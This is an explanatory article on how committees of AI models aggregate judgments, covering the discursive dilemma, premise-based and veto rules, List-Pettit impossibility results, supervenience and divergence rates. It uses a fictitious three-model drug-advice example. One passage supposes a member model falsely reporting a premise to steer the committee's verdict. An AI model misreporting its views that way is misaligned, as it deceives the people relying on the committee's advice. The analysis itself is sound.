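# When a committee of AI models holds a view its members do not: attribution, explanation, auditing and responsibility

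## Committees of AI models and how they state a position

A committee of AI models is several models, or several runs of one model, whose outputs a procedure combines into a single answer. The models are mostly large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Developers build committees because several models together may catch or outvote some of the mistakes that any one model makes. The user normally receives one answer, which is the committee's stated position. The models or runs that contribute to it are the committee's members.

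A committee's stated position can differ from the answers its members would give individually. For example, it can recommend a drug that most of its members would advise against, even when the software has no fault and no member is dishonest. Legal scholars and philosophers explained why this happens in courts and other human groups well before anyone formed committees of language models.

### Four kinds of committee

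*From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), which proposes its own design, sorts earlier systems into those that mainly aggregate answers, those that stage a debate and those that divide the work among their members. Distinguishing four designs helps to explain where a committee's stated position comes from. Developers can add a round of debate to any of the four, and many systems combine more than one design.

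In the simplest design, a program asks one model the same question many times and returns the most frequent answer as the committee's position. The answers vary because a language model picks its words partly at random, but the votes are far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard correction. If any two of N votes have correlation ρ, the N votes are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The paper reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for runs of the same model. Even at 0.53, ten runs are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes. As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

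A second design puts the question to different models and lets them vote. It draws on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Different models are more likely to err independently than copies of one model. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that groups of different models gained from discussion while groups of clones did not. The stated position again comes from a voting rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares consensus, majority vote and a vote that weights each model by the confidence it reports after a debate. These rules can produce different positions from the same answers.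 If two members say no with a confidence of 0.4 each and one says yes with 0.9, the committee's position is no under majority vote and yes under the weighted vote.

In the third design a chair model reads the members' outputs and writes the answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small program of this kind in 2025. According to his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the program sends a question to several companies' models, has them review and rank one another's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" write the final response. xAI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a version of its Grok model, describes a similar commercial system with four or sixteen agents and a leader. The user receives the leader's answer and its tool calls. xAI encrypts the other agents' reasoning and outputs, and includes them in the response only if the developer turns on a setting.

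When a committee has a chair, its stated position is whatever the chair writes, and the chair is usually not bound by any rule for counting votes. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), the chair, called a "representative agent", is prompted to integrate all the agents' perspectives into a "single, coherent conclusion", but is not told how much weight to give a majority. The requirement of coherence matters because voting on each question separately cannot guarantee it.

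Some systems do not combine their models' views into a single position. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, presents Council, a mode of the Researcher tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where the two agree and diverge. The user can also read both full reports, and so can see a disagreement that a different chair model might have played down.

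In the fourth kind of committee, agents have different roles. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, describes a root agent that creates subagents running on the same model, gives each a bounded task and writes the final answer from their results. In the guide's first example, one subagent checks a proposed change to a program for errors, another for security problems and a third for missing tests, and the root agent reconciles their findings. Researcher also has a mode of this kind, Critique, in which one model plans the research and drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. The last agent states the committee's position. Often no member has considered the whole question before then, so there may be no majority view to compare with the answer.

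### Judgments, profiles and rules

Describing precisely when a committee's view departs from its members' views requires a few terms from judgment aggregation, the study of how groups form collective answers to connected yes-or-no questions. Slavkovik (2016) wrote *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* for computer scientists, with software agents in mind, because these agents also have to merge information and agree on what to do.

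A proposition is a statement that is true or false, such as "this drug is safe for this patient". A judgment is the acceptance or rejection of a proposition. An AI model's judgment is best understood as a stable disposition to affirm or deny a proposition whenever someone asks, even when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A single output is evidence of this disposition, but it can mislead. A model that changes its answer when the user rephrases the question has no settled judgment on the proposition.

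This reading makes no claim about consciousness. The philosopher Philip Pettit applied much the same reading to people in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), where each "yes" or "no" in one of the central tables stands for a person's disposition to admit or reject a statement. He argued that some groups have minds of their own in a functional sense, and presented this as compatible with denying any collective consciousness.

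The agenda is the set of connected propositions on which the committee must take a view. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives a formal version in which the agenda also contains each proposition's negation. Each member has a judgment set, which is the set of propositions it accepts. This set should be complete (for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation) and consistent (everything in it could be true at once). The profile is the list of all the members' judgment sets.

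An aggregation rule turns a profile into the committee's judgments. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) define it as a function that assigns one collective result to every admissible profile. Majority voting on each proposition and a "dictatorship", which always adopts the judgments of one fixed member, are both such rules. Their definition allows informal mechanisms without an explicit ballot, and they give combining inputs from several AI agents as an example of the aggregation problem. A chair model fits the definition only loosely, because if it writes partly at random, the same profile may yield different positions on different occasions.

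### Three models and one drug

Later sections return to the following fictitious case. Three models, M1, M2 and M3, advise a doctor on whether to give a patient a drug. All three accept the standard that the drug should be recommended if and only if it is likely to work (p) and safe for this patient (q). The agenda is therefore p, q, "p and q", and their negations. M1 accepts both p and q. M2 judges the drug likely to work but unsafe, and M3 judges it safe but unlikely to work.

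| | p: likely to work | q: safe for this patient | p and q: recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | yes | yes | yes |
| M2 | yes | no | no |
| M3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not. By majority, the drug is likely to work, the drug is safe, and it is false that the drug is both likely to work and safe. Pettit attributes such cases to different majorities supporting the two premises, with only a minority of members belonging to both majorities. Here M1 and M2 support p, M1 and M3 support q, and only M1 supports both.

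The members do not have to be different models. If one model accepts both premises in a third of its runs, only p in another third and only q in the rest, a vote among its runs produces the same bottom row. The committee also does not have to answer all three questions at once. Pettit pointed out that a group that decides issues one at a time by majority, with each member voting for its own reasons, will eventually meet an issue that its earlier decisions already settle. For an AI committee, this could happen within one conversation. The doctor asks on Monday whether the drug is likely to work and on Tuesday whether it is safe, and the committee answers yes both times. On Wednesday the doctor asks whether it is both, and the committee answers no.

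Numerical estimates have the same problem. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's forecast for total output is the product of their other two forecasts. The median forecasts are 106 thousand euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median forecast for total output is 2,900 billion euros.

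### The discursive dilemma

The pattern comes from the law. In work published from 1986 onwards, the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied courts where several judges decide a case together and must justify their verdict by legal doctrine. In their contract case, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds no contract but conduct that would have breached one, and the third finds both a contract and a breach. A majority therefore accepts each ground of liability, yet two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager pointed out that the verdict depends on whether the court counts votes on the grounds or on the outcome. This problem became known as the doctrinal paradox.

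Pettit gave the problem the wider name "discursive dilemma" because it affects any group that reasons from shared considerations to a conclusion, such as an appointment committee, trust, political party or board. He also thought "paradox" was the wrong word for a hard choice. A group can adopt its members' majority view on every issue and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and accept that it may overrule most of its members on some issue. In 2002, Pettit and the political theorist Christian List gave the problem its first mathematical treatment, proving that it extends well beyond majority voting. Grandi traces earlier versions of the paradox to work by Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

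### How the premise-based rule restores consistency

One way to avoid this inconsistency is the premise-based rule, under which the committee votes only on p and on q, then derives its answer on "p and q" from the two results. In the running example, both premises pass by two votes to one, so the committee recommends the drug. Its three judgments are now consistent, and it can give the doctor a reason for the recommendation. But two of the three members, M2 and M3, would not have recommended the drug.

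A group that follows the premise-based rule can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the rule commits the group to the sacrifice, although all three employees reject it.

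The premise-based rule can also block an action that most members support. In another of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, which Pettit retells, a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore want a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so under the premise-based rule the court does not order a retrial.

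The committee could also restore consistency by withholding the drug, as two members would, and giving up one of the premises. It could declare the drug unsafe, for example, although two of the three members think it safe. Pettit considers this an equally real option that the legal literature had neglected. In the running example, only four combinations of answers are consistent: yes to everything, yes to p alone, yes to q alone, and no to everything. The majority's answers don't match any of these, so any consistent position overrules a majority on at least one question, and the committee's rule determines only which. A committee that votes only on the recommendation and says nothing about p and q avoids stating a contradiction, but the problem returns when the doctor asks for its reasons.

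The premise-based rule gives an answer with reasons that support it, but the logic does not show that it gives the better medical advice. Two members have each found what they consider a sufficient reason to withhold the drug, and a cautious doctor might well want to know that. Committees with divided roles can come close to following the rule without anyone having chosen it. If one agent reports on effectiveness, another reports on safety, and a root agent combines the two reports, the conclusion follows from findings on the premises, though each finding comes from one specialist instead of a majority.

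### The autonomy thesis

According to the autonomy thesis, which the example illustrates, when a group keeps its judgments consistent across connected propositions, its judgment on a proposition need not match, or follow from, its members' judgments on that same proposition. In List and Pettit (2006), *Group agency and supervenience*, the group's judgments still depend on its members, but on their whole sets of judgments across many propositions. Anyone who knows the judgments of M1, M2 and M3 on all the propositions, and knows that the committee uses the premise-based rule, can work out that it will recommend the drug, but knowing only how the three would vote on the recommendation is not enough.

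"Autonomy" here means that a committee's view can differ from its members' views, unlike in "autonomous AI", where it usually means acting without human control. A committee can hold a position that its members reject even if a doctor checks every answer before acting on it. A single model that runs a warehouse unsupervised lacks this kind of autonomy because it has no members.

Once the committee has recommended the drug, the doctor may ask whether the recommendation is the committee's own view, M1's view that happened to prevail, or nobody's view. Explaining the recommendation is also difficult, because M2 would sincerely argue against it if asked to justify it, while M1 would defend it for reasons that neither of the other models fully shares. A hospital that wants to audit the system has to decide what it learns by testing the three models separately, when two of them give the opposite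 answer to the committee's. If the patient is harmed, someone has to decide who is responsible for advice that most of the models would not have given.

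## Why a consistent committee's view does not follow from its members' views question by question

Whether the committee recommends the drug depends on its members, but their votes on that question alone do not determine it. Philosophers call this kind of dependence "supervenience". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the usual definition: one set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, if and only if things cannot differ in A unless they differ in B. B then determines A, because things with the same B properties must have the same A properties. For example, if mental characteristics supervene on the nervous system, two people cannot differ in their minds without differing in their nervous systems.

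For a committee, A consists of the committee's judgments and B of its members' judgments. The claim comes in two forms, which differ in how much of B each committee judgment may depend on. Let Jᵢ(φ) be 1 if member i accepts the proposition φ and 0 if it does not, and let J(φ) record the committee's judgment in the same way. Under proposition-wise supervenience, the committee's judgment on φ can change only if some member's judgment on φ changes. In symbols, for each φ on the agenda there is a function f_φ such that, for every profile,

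J(φ) = f_φ(J₁(φ), …, Jₙ(φ)).

Under set-wise supervenience, the committee's judgments can change only if something changes somewhere in the members' judgment sets. If Jᵢ without brackets stands for the whole judgment set of member i, and J for the committee's, then

J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ),

where F is the aggregation rule. Any committee that satisfies the proposition-wise form also satisfies the set-wise form, but the reverse does not hold.

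### The same votes on the recommendation, but different advice

Suppose M1, M2 and M3 advise on two patients, and the committee uses the premise-based rule for both. For the first patient, their judgments are the same as in the running example. For the second, M1 again accepts both premises, that the drug is likely to work and that it is safe, but M2 and M3 reject both.

| | First patient: p | First patient: q | First patient: p and q | Second patient: p | Second patient: q | Second patient: p and q |
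|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| M2 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| M3 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

For both patients, the first model votes yes on "p and q" and the other two vote no. Yet the committee recommends the drug for the first patient and not for the second. No function of these votes alone can produce both results, because it would have to turn the same input, (1, 0, 0), into 1 for one patient and 0 for the other. Giving some members more weight would not help, since no member's vote on "p and q" changes.

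The committee's judgments still supervene set-wise on its members' judgments, meaning that the members' judgments on all the questions together determine the committee's. M2 accepts p only for the first patient, and M3 accepts q only for the first patient. These differences on the premises change the committee's advice, although M2 and M3 each give the same answer for both patients on whether to recommend the drug.

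The committee could vote on the recommendation directly, so that its answer depended only on those votes. But if it also voted on p and q, it would contradict itself about the first patient. The example therefore leaves open whether another rule could decide each question only from the votes on it and keep the committee consistent.

### The theorem of 2002

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no rule can do this if it also treats all members alike and all propositions alike. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose agenda X contains at least two basic propositions p and q, their conjunction "p and q", and the negation of that conjunction. It uses the following conditions, in which ¬φ means "not φ".

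| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exists for all complete and consistent J₁, …, Jₙ ⊆ X |
| Anonymity | Exchanging judgment sets among the members leaves the result unchanged | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)) for every permutation σ of the members |
| Systematicity | The committee's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions | There is a single function f such that J(φ) = f(J₁(φ), …, Jₙ(φ)) for every φ in X and every profile |
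| Complete output | The committee accepts every proposition or its negation | φ ∈ J or ¬φ ∈ J for every φ in X |
| Consistent output | Everything the committee accepts could be true at once | Some assignment of truth values makes every φ in J true |

According to the theorem, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions. The 2002 paper states the last one slightly differently. For consistency, it requires only that a judgment set never contain both a proposition and its negation, but it also requires deductive closure, which means the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. Together, these two requirements imply the stronger consistency in the table.

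List and Pettit regard universal domain as hard to contest, because a rule's success should not depend on which judgments the members happen to hold. The developer of a model committee has the same reason to want it, since nobody knows in advance which combinations of answers the models will give. The condition covers only members with consistent judgments, and a language model may contradict itself. This does not weaken the theorem, because a rule that also handles inconsistent members must still handle consistent ones, and those are enough to prove the theorem. List and Pettit also find anonymity compelling, but they acknowledge that systematicity is more controversial.

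### The proof for three members

Systematicity requires the committee to treat two propositions alike if exactly the same members accept them. Anonymity requires it to ignore which members these are. The committee's view on a proposition can therefore depend only on how many members accept it. In the running example, M1 and M2 accept p, M1 and M3 accept q, and M2 and M3 accept "not (p and q)", so two members accept each of these three propositions, while only M1 accepts "p and q".

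Suppose first that two acceptances suffice. The committee then accepts p, q and "not (p and q)", which cannot all be true. Now suppose that two acceptances do not suffice. The committee then accepts none of the three. Because its output must be complete, it has to accept the negation of each, so it accepts "not p", "not q" and "p and q". That is also inconsistent, because "p and q" cannot be true when p is false. These are the only two cases, so no rule for three members meets all the conditions.

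The proof extends to five, seven or any larger odd number of members. We can add members to the original three in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one acceptance to p, one to q and one to "not (p and q)", so the three propositions still have equal numbers of acceptances and the same argument applies. For an even number of members, List and Pettit use a profile in which half the members accept "p and q" and half accept its negation. The committee must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

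The proof covers majority voting, rules that require two thirds of the votes or unanimity, and even rules under which the minority wins. The premise-based rule is consistent in the running example because it breaks systematicity. Two members accept p and two accept "not (p and q)", but the committee accepts the first and rejects the second.

### What independence alone rules out

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) splits systematicity into two requirements, independence and neutrality. Independence requires the committee's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality requires the committee to use the same criterion for every proposition. Proposition-wise supervenience needs only independence, because its formula has a separate function f_φ for each proposition, whereas systematicity requires one function f for all of them.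 For example, a committee could require three votes to call a drug safe but only one to call it unsafe, and each judgment would still supervene on the votes about that proposition.

The theorem of 2002 therefore does not, by itself, exclude proposition-wise supervenience. On the small agenda of the running example, one rule that treats members equally achieves it. The committee accepts each of p, q and "p and q" if all three members accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. All three members accept "p and q" exactly when all three accept p and all three accept q, so the committee's answers are always consistent. Under this rule, the committee in the running example answers no to all three questions.

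This veto rule is also the only one available there if the members have equal weight and the committee must adopt any judgment they all share. Suppose all three members accept q. The committee then accepts q too, so it must accept either both p and "p and q" or neither. The members who accept "p and q" are exactly those who accept p, so the same number of acceptances must suffice for each. By the same reasoning, that number is also the same for q. If two acceptances sufficed, the committee in the running example would accept p and q and would have to accept "p and q" on M1's vote alone, so one acceptance would suffice as well. But if one acceptance sufficed, and M1 accepted only p, M2 only q and M3 neither, the committee would accept both premises and would have to accept a conjunction that all three members reject. The committee must therefore require all three members to accept a proposition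 before it does.

The veto rule gives inconsistent answers in the running example if the doctor also asks whether the drug has at least one of the two merits, "p or q". M1, M2 and M3 all say yes, so the committee must say yes. But it also denies that the drug is likely to work, because M3 denies it, and that the drug is safe, because M2 denies it. Once this question is added, no rule can guarantee consistent answers if it gives the three members equal weight, adopts any answer they all give, and decides each question only by the votes on that question.

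### Agendas that leave only a dictator

Dropping anonymity, the requirement that members have equal weight, helps very little. *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* (Pauly and van Hees, 2006) shows that, on List and Pettit's agendas, keeping systematicity without anonymity leaves only dictatorships, which copy one fixed member. It also shows that, on a narrower class of agendas, replacing systematicity with independence leaves only dictatorships and constant rules, which give the same answers whatever the members think.

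Respect for unanimity, as List formulates it, requires the committee to adopt any judgment set that all its members share. This excludes constant rules. Dokow and Holzman added this condition to universal domain, complete and consistent output, and independence, and identified exactly which agendas then allow only dictatorships. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, also proved that these agendas allow only dictatorships. On every other agenda, some non-dictatorial rule meets all the conditions, as the veto rule does on the agenda of the running example.

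These results apply to agendas with enough logical connections between their propositions. The main requirement is that the agenda be "totally blocked", meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. Proposition A conditionally entails proposition B if A and some further propositions on the agenda together entail B. These further propositions must be compatible with A, and also with the negation of B. For example, p conditionally entails "p and q", because p and q together entail it.

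The agenda of the running example has many such links but is not totally blocked. Links lead from p to "p and q", and from there to q. Given "not (p and q)", a link also leads from p to "not q". But no link leads from a negative proposition, such as "not p", to a positive one. Adding "p or q" to the agenda creates such a link, because if the drug is not likely to work but has at least one of the two merits, it must be safe. Chains then lead from every proposition to every other.

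Because of these links, members who can decide one proposition can also decide the next. Call a set of members a winning coalition for p if the committee accepts p whenever exactly those members accept it. Suppose that M1 and M2 form a winning coalition for p, that only they accept p, and that all three members accept q. The committee then accepts both p and q, so it must accept "p and q", which only M1 and M2 accept. They are therefore a winning coalition for "p and q" too. On a totally blocked agenda, repeating this reasoning along the chains shows that every proposition has the same winning coalitions.

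If the committee has three members, one of them must be a dictator. Whenever some members accept a proposition, the others accept its negation, and the committee must accept exactly one of the two. So for any division of the members into two sides, exactly one side is a winning coalition. If no member could win alone, every pair would win. In the running example, the committee would then accept p because M1 and M2 do, and q because M1 and M3 do. It would therefore have to accept "p and q", which only M1 accepts, so M1 would win alone after all. Some member must therefore be able to win alone. Two members cannot both be able to, since the committee could then accept p because one of them does and q because the other does, while all three rejected "p and q". If M1 is the member who can win alone, every coalition that includes M1 wins and every other coalition loses, so the committee's view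 is M1's view.

List's more general proof uses a second, milder condition on the agenda. The agenda must contain an inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, and also if some even number of them are negated. The set p, q and "not (p and q)" qualifies, because negating p and q makes it consistent. Nehring and Puppe showed that this second condition is unnecessary for a totally blocked agenda if the rule is monotonic, which means that gaining a supporter never causes an accepted proposition to be rejected.

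Another theorem, by Mongin, applies to the premise-based rule. As List reports it, Mongin required independence only for basic propositions such as p and q, but also required the group to accept any proposition that all its members accept. On a certain class of agendas, only dictatorships meet both requirements along with universal domain and complete, consistent output. On those agendas, a committee without a dictator that decides each basic proposition only by the votes on that proposition must sometimes reject a proposition that every member accepts. The employees whose premise votes committed them to giving up a pay rise, though each opposed it, show how this can happen.

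### Rankings and estimates

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar theorem about rankings in 1951. Majority voting works well for two options, and Kenneth May showed in 1952 that it is the only procedure with a certain small set of attractive properties. With three options, it can produce a cycle. If one member ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and the third z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no procedure can guarantee a coherent group ranking if it accepts every combination of individual rankings, follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and ranks each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair.

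Dietrich and List treat a ranking as a set of judgments such as "x is better than y", and derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from their own theorem about independence. List and Pettit suggest, in their 2004 comparison of the two results, also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, that independence points to a property underlying both impossibilities. A committee whose models rank one another's answers, as in Karpathy's program, can therefore run into the same difficulty even if no model is asked a yes-or-no question.

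Many committees give numbers, such as a dose or a probability, and Dietrich and List proved a further theorem for these cases in 2026. It applies when values for three or more quantities can conflict even though any smaller selection of them would be compatible, as with output per worker, number of workers and total output. No rule can then satisfy universal domain, consistency, anonymity, independence for each quantity and two further conditions. First, if the members split into two camps, each with its own set of estimates, the rule must not favour either set, so the same camp must prevail if the two camps exchange estimates. Second, the result must stay the same when another member comes to agree with it.

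Dietrich and List accept that independence is open to question. A committee's estimate of total output might reasonably depend on what the members think about productivity and employment, as well as their estimates of the total. But they prove that if a rule accepts every profile of consistent estimates and violates independence, a member can sometimes gain by misreporting. Under the premise-based rule, for example, a member can change the committee's answer to one question by misreporting its view on another. M2 thinks the drug is likely to work but unsafe, and so opposes recommending it. If M2 falsely reports that the drug is unlikely to work, p fails by two votes to one and the committee withholds the drug, as M2 wanted.

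### What the committee's view depends on

List and Pettit concluded in 2006 that a rational group's judgments supervene set-wise on its members' judgments, but not in general proposition-wise. That is, the members' judgments on all the questions together settle the group's judgments, but their judgments on one question don't always settle the group's judgment on that question. List and Pettit held that this makes group agency "nothing mysterious", since the group's attitudes still depend on what its members contribute. They kept both parts of this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On List's summary in *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and intentions to groups, but group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The group's dependence on its members requires only the members and the way they are organised, taken together, and whether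 this makes the group an agent in its own right is a separate question.

The members' judgment sets and the rule determine the committee's position, but one cannot infer the judgment sets from that position. In the running example, a committee that uses the premise-based rule recommends the drug, and it would also do so if all three models accepted both premises.

Ross (2006) argues in *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* that there are empirical reasons to doubt even the set-wise form, though he uses the analogy with Arrow's theorem to help explain why List and Pettit could not derive an impossibility theorem for it. For committees of models, the set-wise form is false if the base contains only the members' judgments and not the rule for combining them. The same three judgment sets lead to a recommendation under the premise-based rule but not under a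 majority vote on the recommendation.

The base therefore has to include the members' outputs, the aggregation rule, any chair model, the prompts, the order in which questions and outputs arrive, any stored past decisions, and the random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Supervenience on this full base is nearly trivial, because a program's output depends on its instructions, inputs and stored data. The informative part of List and Pettit's conclusion is that the members' votes on the question at hand are generally too small a base.

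Outputs belong in the base because a model disposed to accept p in most of its runs may reject it in the run whose output the committee uses. Prompts can also change the outputs. If M3's prompt includes M1's answer, M3 may accept a premise that it would have rejected alone. The judgments that the models would give separately then no longer determine what the committee receives from them.

A chair model adds judgments of its own. List and Pettit describe groups that appoint one person to settle the group's view, or only to resolve contradictions in the members' votes. A chair with that narrower power would have nothing to decide for the second patient, since the majority's answers there are consistent. For the first patient, given the same judgments from the members, one chair might follow the votes on the premises and recommend the drug, while another might reject q because M2's safety objection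 seems serious, and withhold the drug. An instruction in the chair's prompt to withhold any drug whose safety a member doubts could lead the first chair to withhold it too.

The order of the questions can matter even when the committee has no chair. Suppose the committee takes a majority vote on each question in turn, but never contradicts an earlier answer. If the doctor asks about p, then q, then "p and q", the committee answers yes three times. If the doctor starts with "p and q", the committee answers no. If p comes next, the committee answers yes and must then answer no to q, declaring the drug unsafe although two of its three members think it safe. If q comes second instead, the committee answers yes and must then answer no to p, declaring the drug unlikely to work. The same members' views can thus produce three different positions, each consistent.

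This makes stored decisions part of the base too. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it must take its earlier promises into account or revise them. A model committee does this only if its software records its earlier decisions and uses them. If the answers about p and q are still in the conversation and bind the committee, it recommends the drug. If the doctor opens a new conversation and asks only for the recommendation, the majority votes no.

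Random seeds affect what the members and the chair say, and sometimes the rule too. An even number of numerical estimates can have two different middle values, and Dietrich and List mention choosing between them at random as one way to extend the median rule. That choice makes the rule nondeterministic. If the base leaves out the seeds, the rest of it determines only the probability of each answer.

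## How far and how often a committee departs from its members

Under the premise-based rule, the committee in the running example overrules two of its three members. With one more condition, it can overrule all three, as in Pettit's case of the employees and their pay rise. Let r be the proposition that no better treatment exists, and suppose all three models now accept that the drug should be recommended if and only if p, q and r are all true. M1 still accepts p and q but thinks a better treatment exists. M2 and M3 keep their earlier doubts but accept r.

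| | p: likely to work | q: safe for this patient | r: no better treatment | p, q and r: recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| M2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| M3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Committee (premise-based) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the committee recommends a drug that every member advises against. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives the same pattern for three people.

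If there are only two premises and both pass, the three members cannot all reject the recommendation. Each member who rejects it must reject at least one premise, so if all three do, there are at least three rejections. A premise that passes has at most one rejection, so two passing premises have at most two, and at least one member must accept both. Three passing premises can have up to three rejections, which is exactly enough.

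Adding members does not change this minimum. In a committee of n members, fewer than n/2 reject any premise that passes, so fewer than n reject either of two such premises, and at least one member must accept both. One such member can be enough. In a committee of 101, 51 members could accept p and 51 could accept q, with only one member accepting both. The committee would then recommend the drug against the advice of the other 100.

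When any one of several reasons is enough to justify a step, as in the retrial case, the premise-based rule can also block a step that every member supports. Suppose the committee must warn the doctor if the drug could damage the kidneys, cause an allergic reaction or interact with another medicine, and each of the three models sees only one of these dangers, different from the others'. All three models would give a warning, but each danger is rejected by two votes to one, so a premise-based committee gives no warning.

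List also cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in which Californians voted separately on three related environmental proposals. Two passed and one failed, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. This was not a discursive dilemma, because the voters were not deriving a conclusion from the three proposals. It would have become one if the state had also held a vote on the winning combination and a majority had rejected it, as List expects they would have.

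### When the committee's view follows question by question

A committee can rule out such recommendations by using the veto rule described earlier, under which it accepts a proposition only if all its members do. Its answers on p, q and "p and q" are then always consistent, and each answer depends only on the members' votes on that question. The same holds for a conjunction of three or more premises, so a committee using the veto rule would withhold the drug in the case above.

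The drawback is that one objection blocks a recommendation, however many members support it, so adding even competent members makes the committee less likely to recommend a good drug. Suppose the drug is effective and safe, and each member independently recognises this with probability 0.81. The probability that all members recognise it is 0.53 for a committee of three, but only 0.15 for a committee of nine.

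The veto rule also treats acceptance and rejection unequally, so the wording of the question can decide the answer. In the running example, M1 and M3 think the drug is safe and M2 thinks it is unsafe. If the developer requires unanimity for "safe", the committee declares the drug unsafe, but if unanimity is required for "unsafe", it declares the drug safe. Treating them unequally may be acceptable where a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no, but it needs a reason of that kind.

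When members give numbers, the counterpart of the veto rule is to take the lowest value any member gives, one of the rules Dietrich and List discuss. This rule does not guarantee consistency. In their example of three economic forecasts, the lowest estimates are 87 thousand euros of output per worker and 25 million workers, which multiply to a total output of 2,175 billion euros, but the lowest estimate of total output is 2,756 billion.

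A dictatorship also avoids inconsistency if the decisive member is consistent, but the other models then offer no protection against that member's mistakes.

If all members have the same judgment set, a majority vote on each question reproduces it. They must agree on the premises as well as the conclusion. In the case with three premises, every member rejects the conclusion and the committee still accepts it.

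Members can also disagree without producing an inconsistency. List identified one condition, unidimensional alignment, which holds if the members can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. Suppose M1 accepts both premises, M2 accepts only p, and M3 now accepts neither. In the order M1, M2, M3, opinion on p splits between M2 and M3, while opinion on q and on "p and q" splits between M1 and M2. The majority accepts p and rejects the other two, as M2 does. With an odd number of members, the majority on every question includes the member in the middle of the line, so the majority's answers match that member's and are consistent.

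The running example has no such order. M3 is alone in rejecting p, M2 is alone in rejecting q, and M1 is alone in accepting "p and q". All three would therefore have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Models that differ only in how cautious they are might often be aligned, but a developer cannot assume this when one model focuses on safety and another on effectiveness.

### Calculating the divergence rate

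The divergence rate is the share of cases in which the committee's verdict differs from the verdict that most members give when asked directly. Few researchers have studied how often this happens. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes List's work as the only earlier theoretical result on how likely the paradox is, and states that it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

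Suppose that each of three members accepts p with probability 0.7 and q with probability 0.7. The members judge independently of one another, and each member's judgment on p is independent of its judgment on q. For the premise-based rule, the calculation is as follows:

- A premise passes if all three members accept it or exactly two do: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.
- Both premises pass with probability 0.784² ≈ 0.615, so this is how often the committee recommends the drug.

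For a direct vote on the recommendation:

- One member accepts both premises with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- At least two of the three do so with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.118 + 0.367 = 0.485.

The difference is 0.130, so the two procedures diverge about 13% of the time. Subtracting gives the divergence rate because the procedures can differ in only one direction. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that if a majority accepts the conclusion, the premise-based rule accepts it too, since everyone in that majority also accepts each premise.

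We can check the result by counting profiles. With three members and two premises, the procedures differ only if one member accepts both premises, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. These judgment sets have probabilities 0.49, 0.21 and 0.21, and the three members can hold them in six ways. The rate is therefore 6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.130, as before. Since the committee recommends the drug in 61.5% of cases, a majority of its members opposes about one in five of its recommendations.

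The same assumptions give the following results for other rules.

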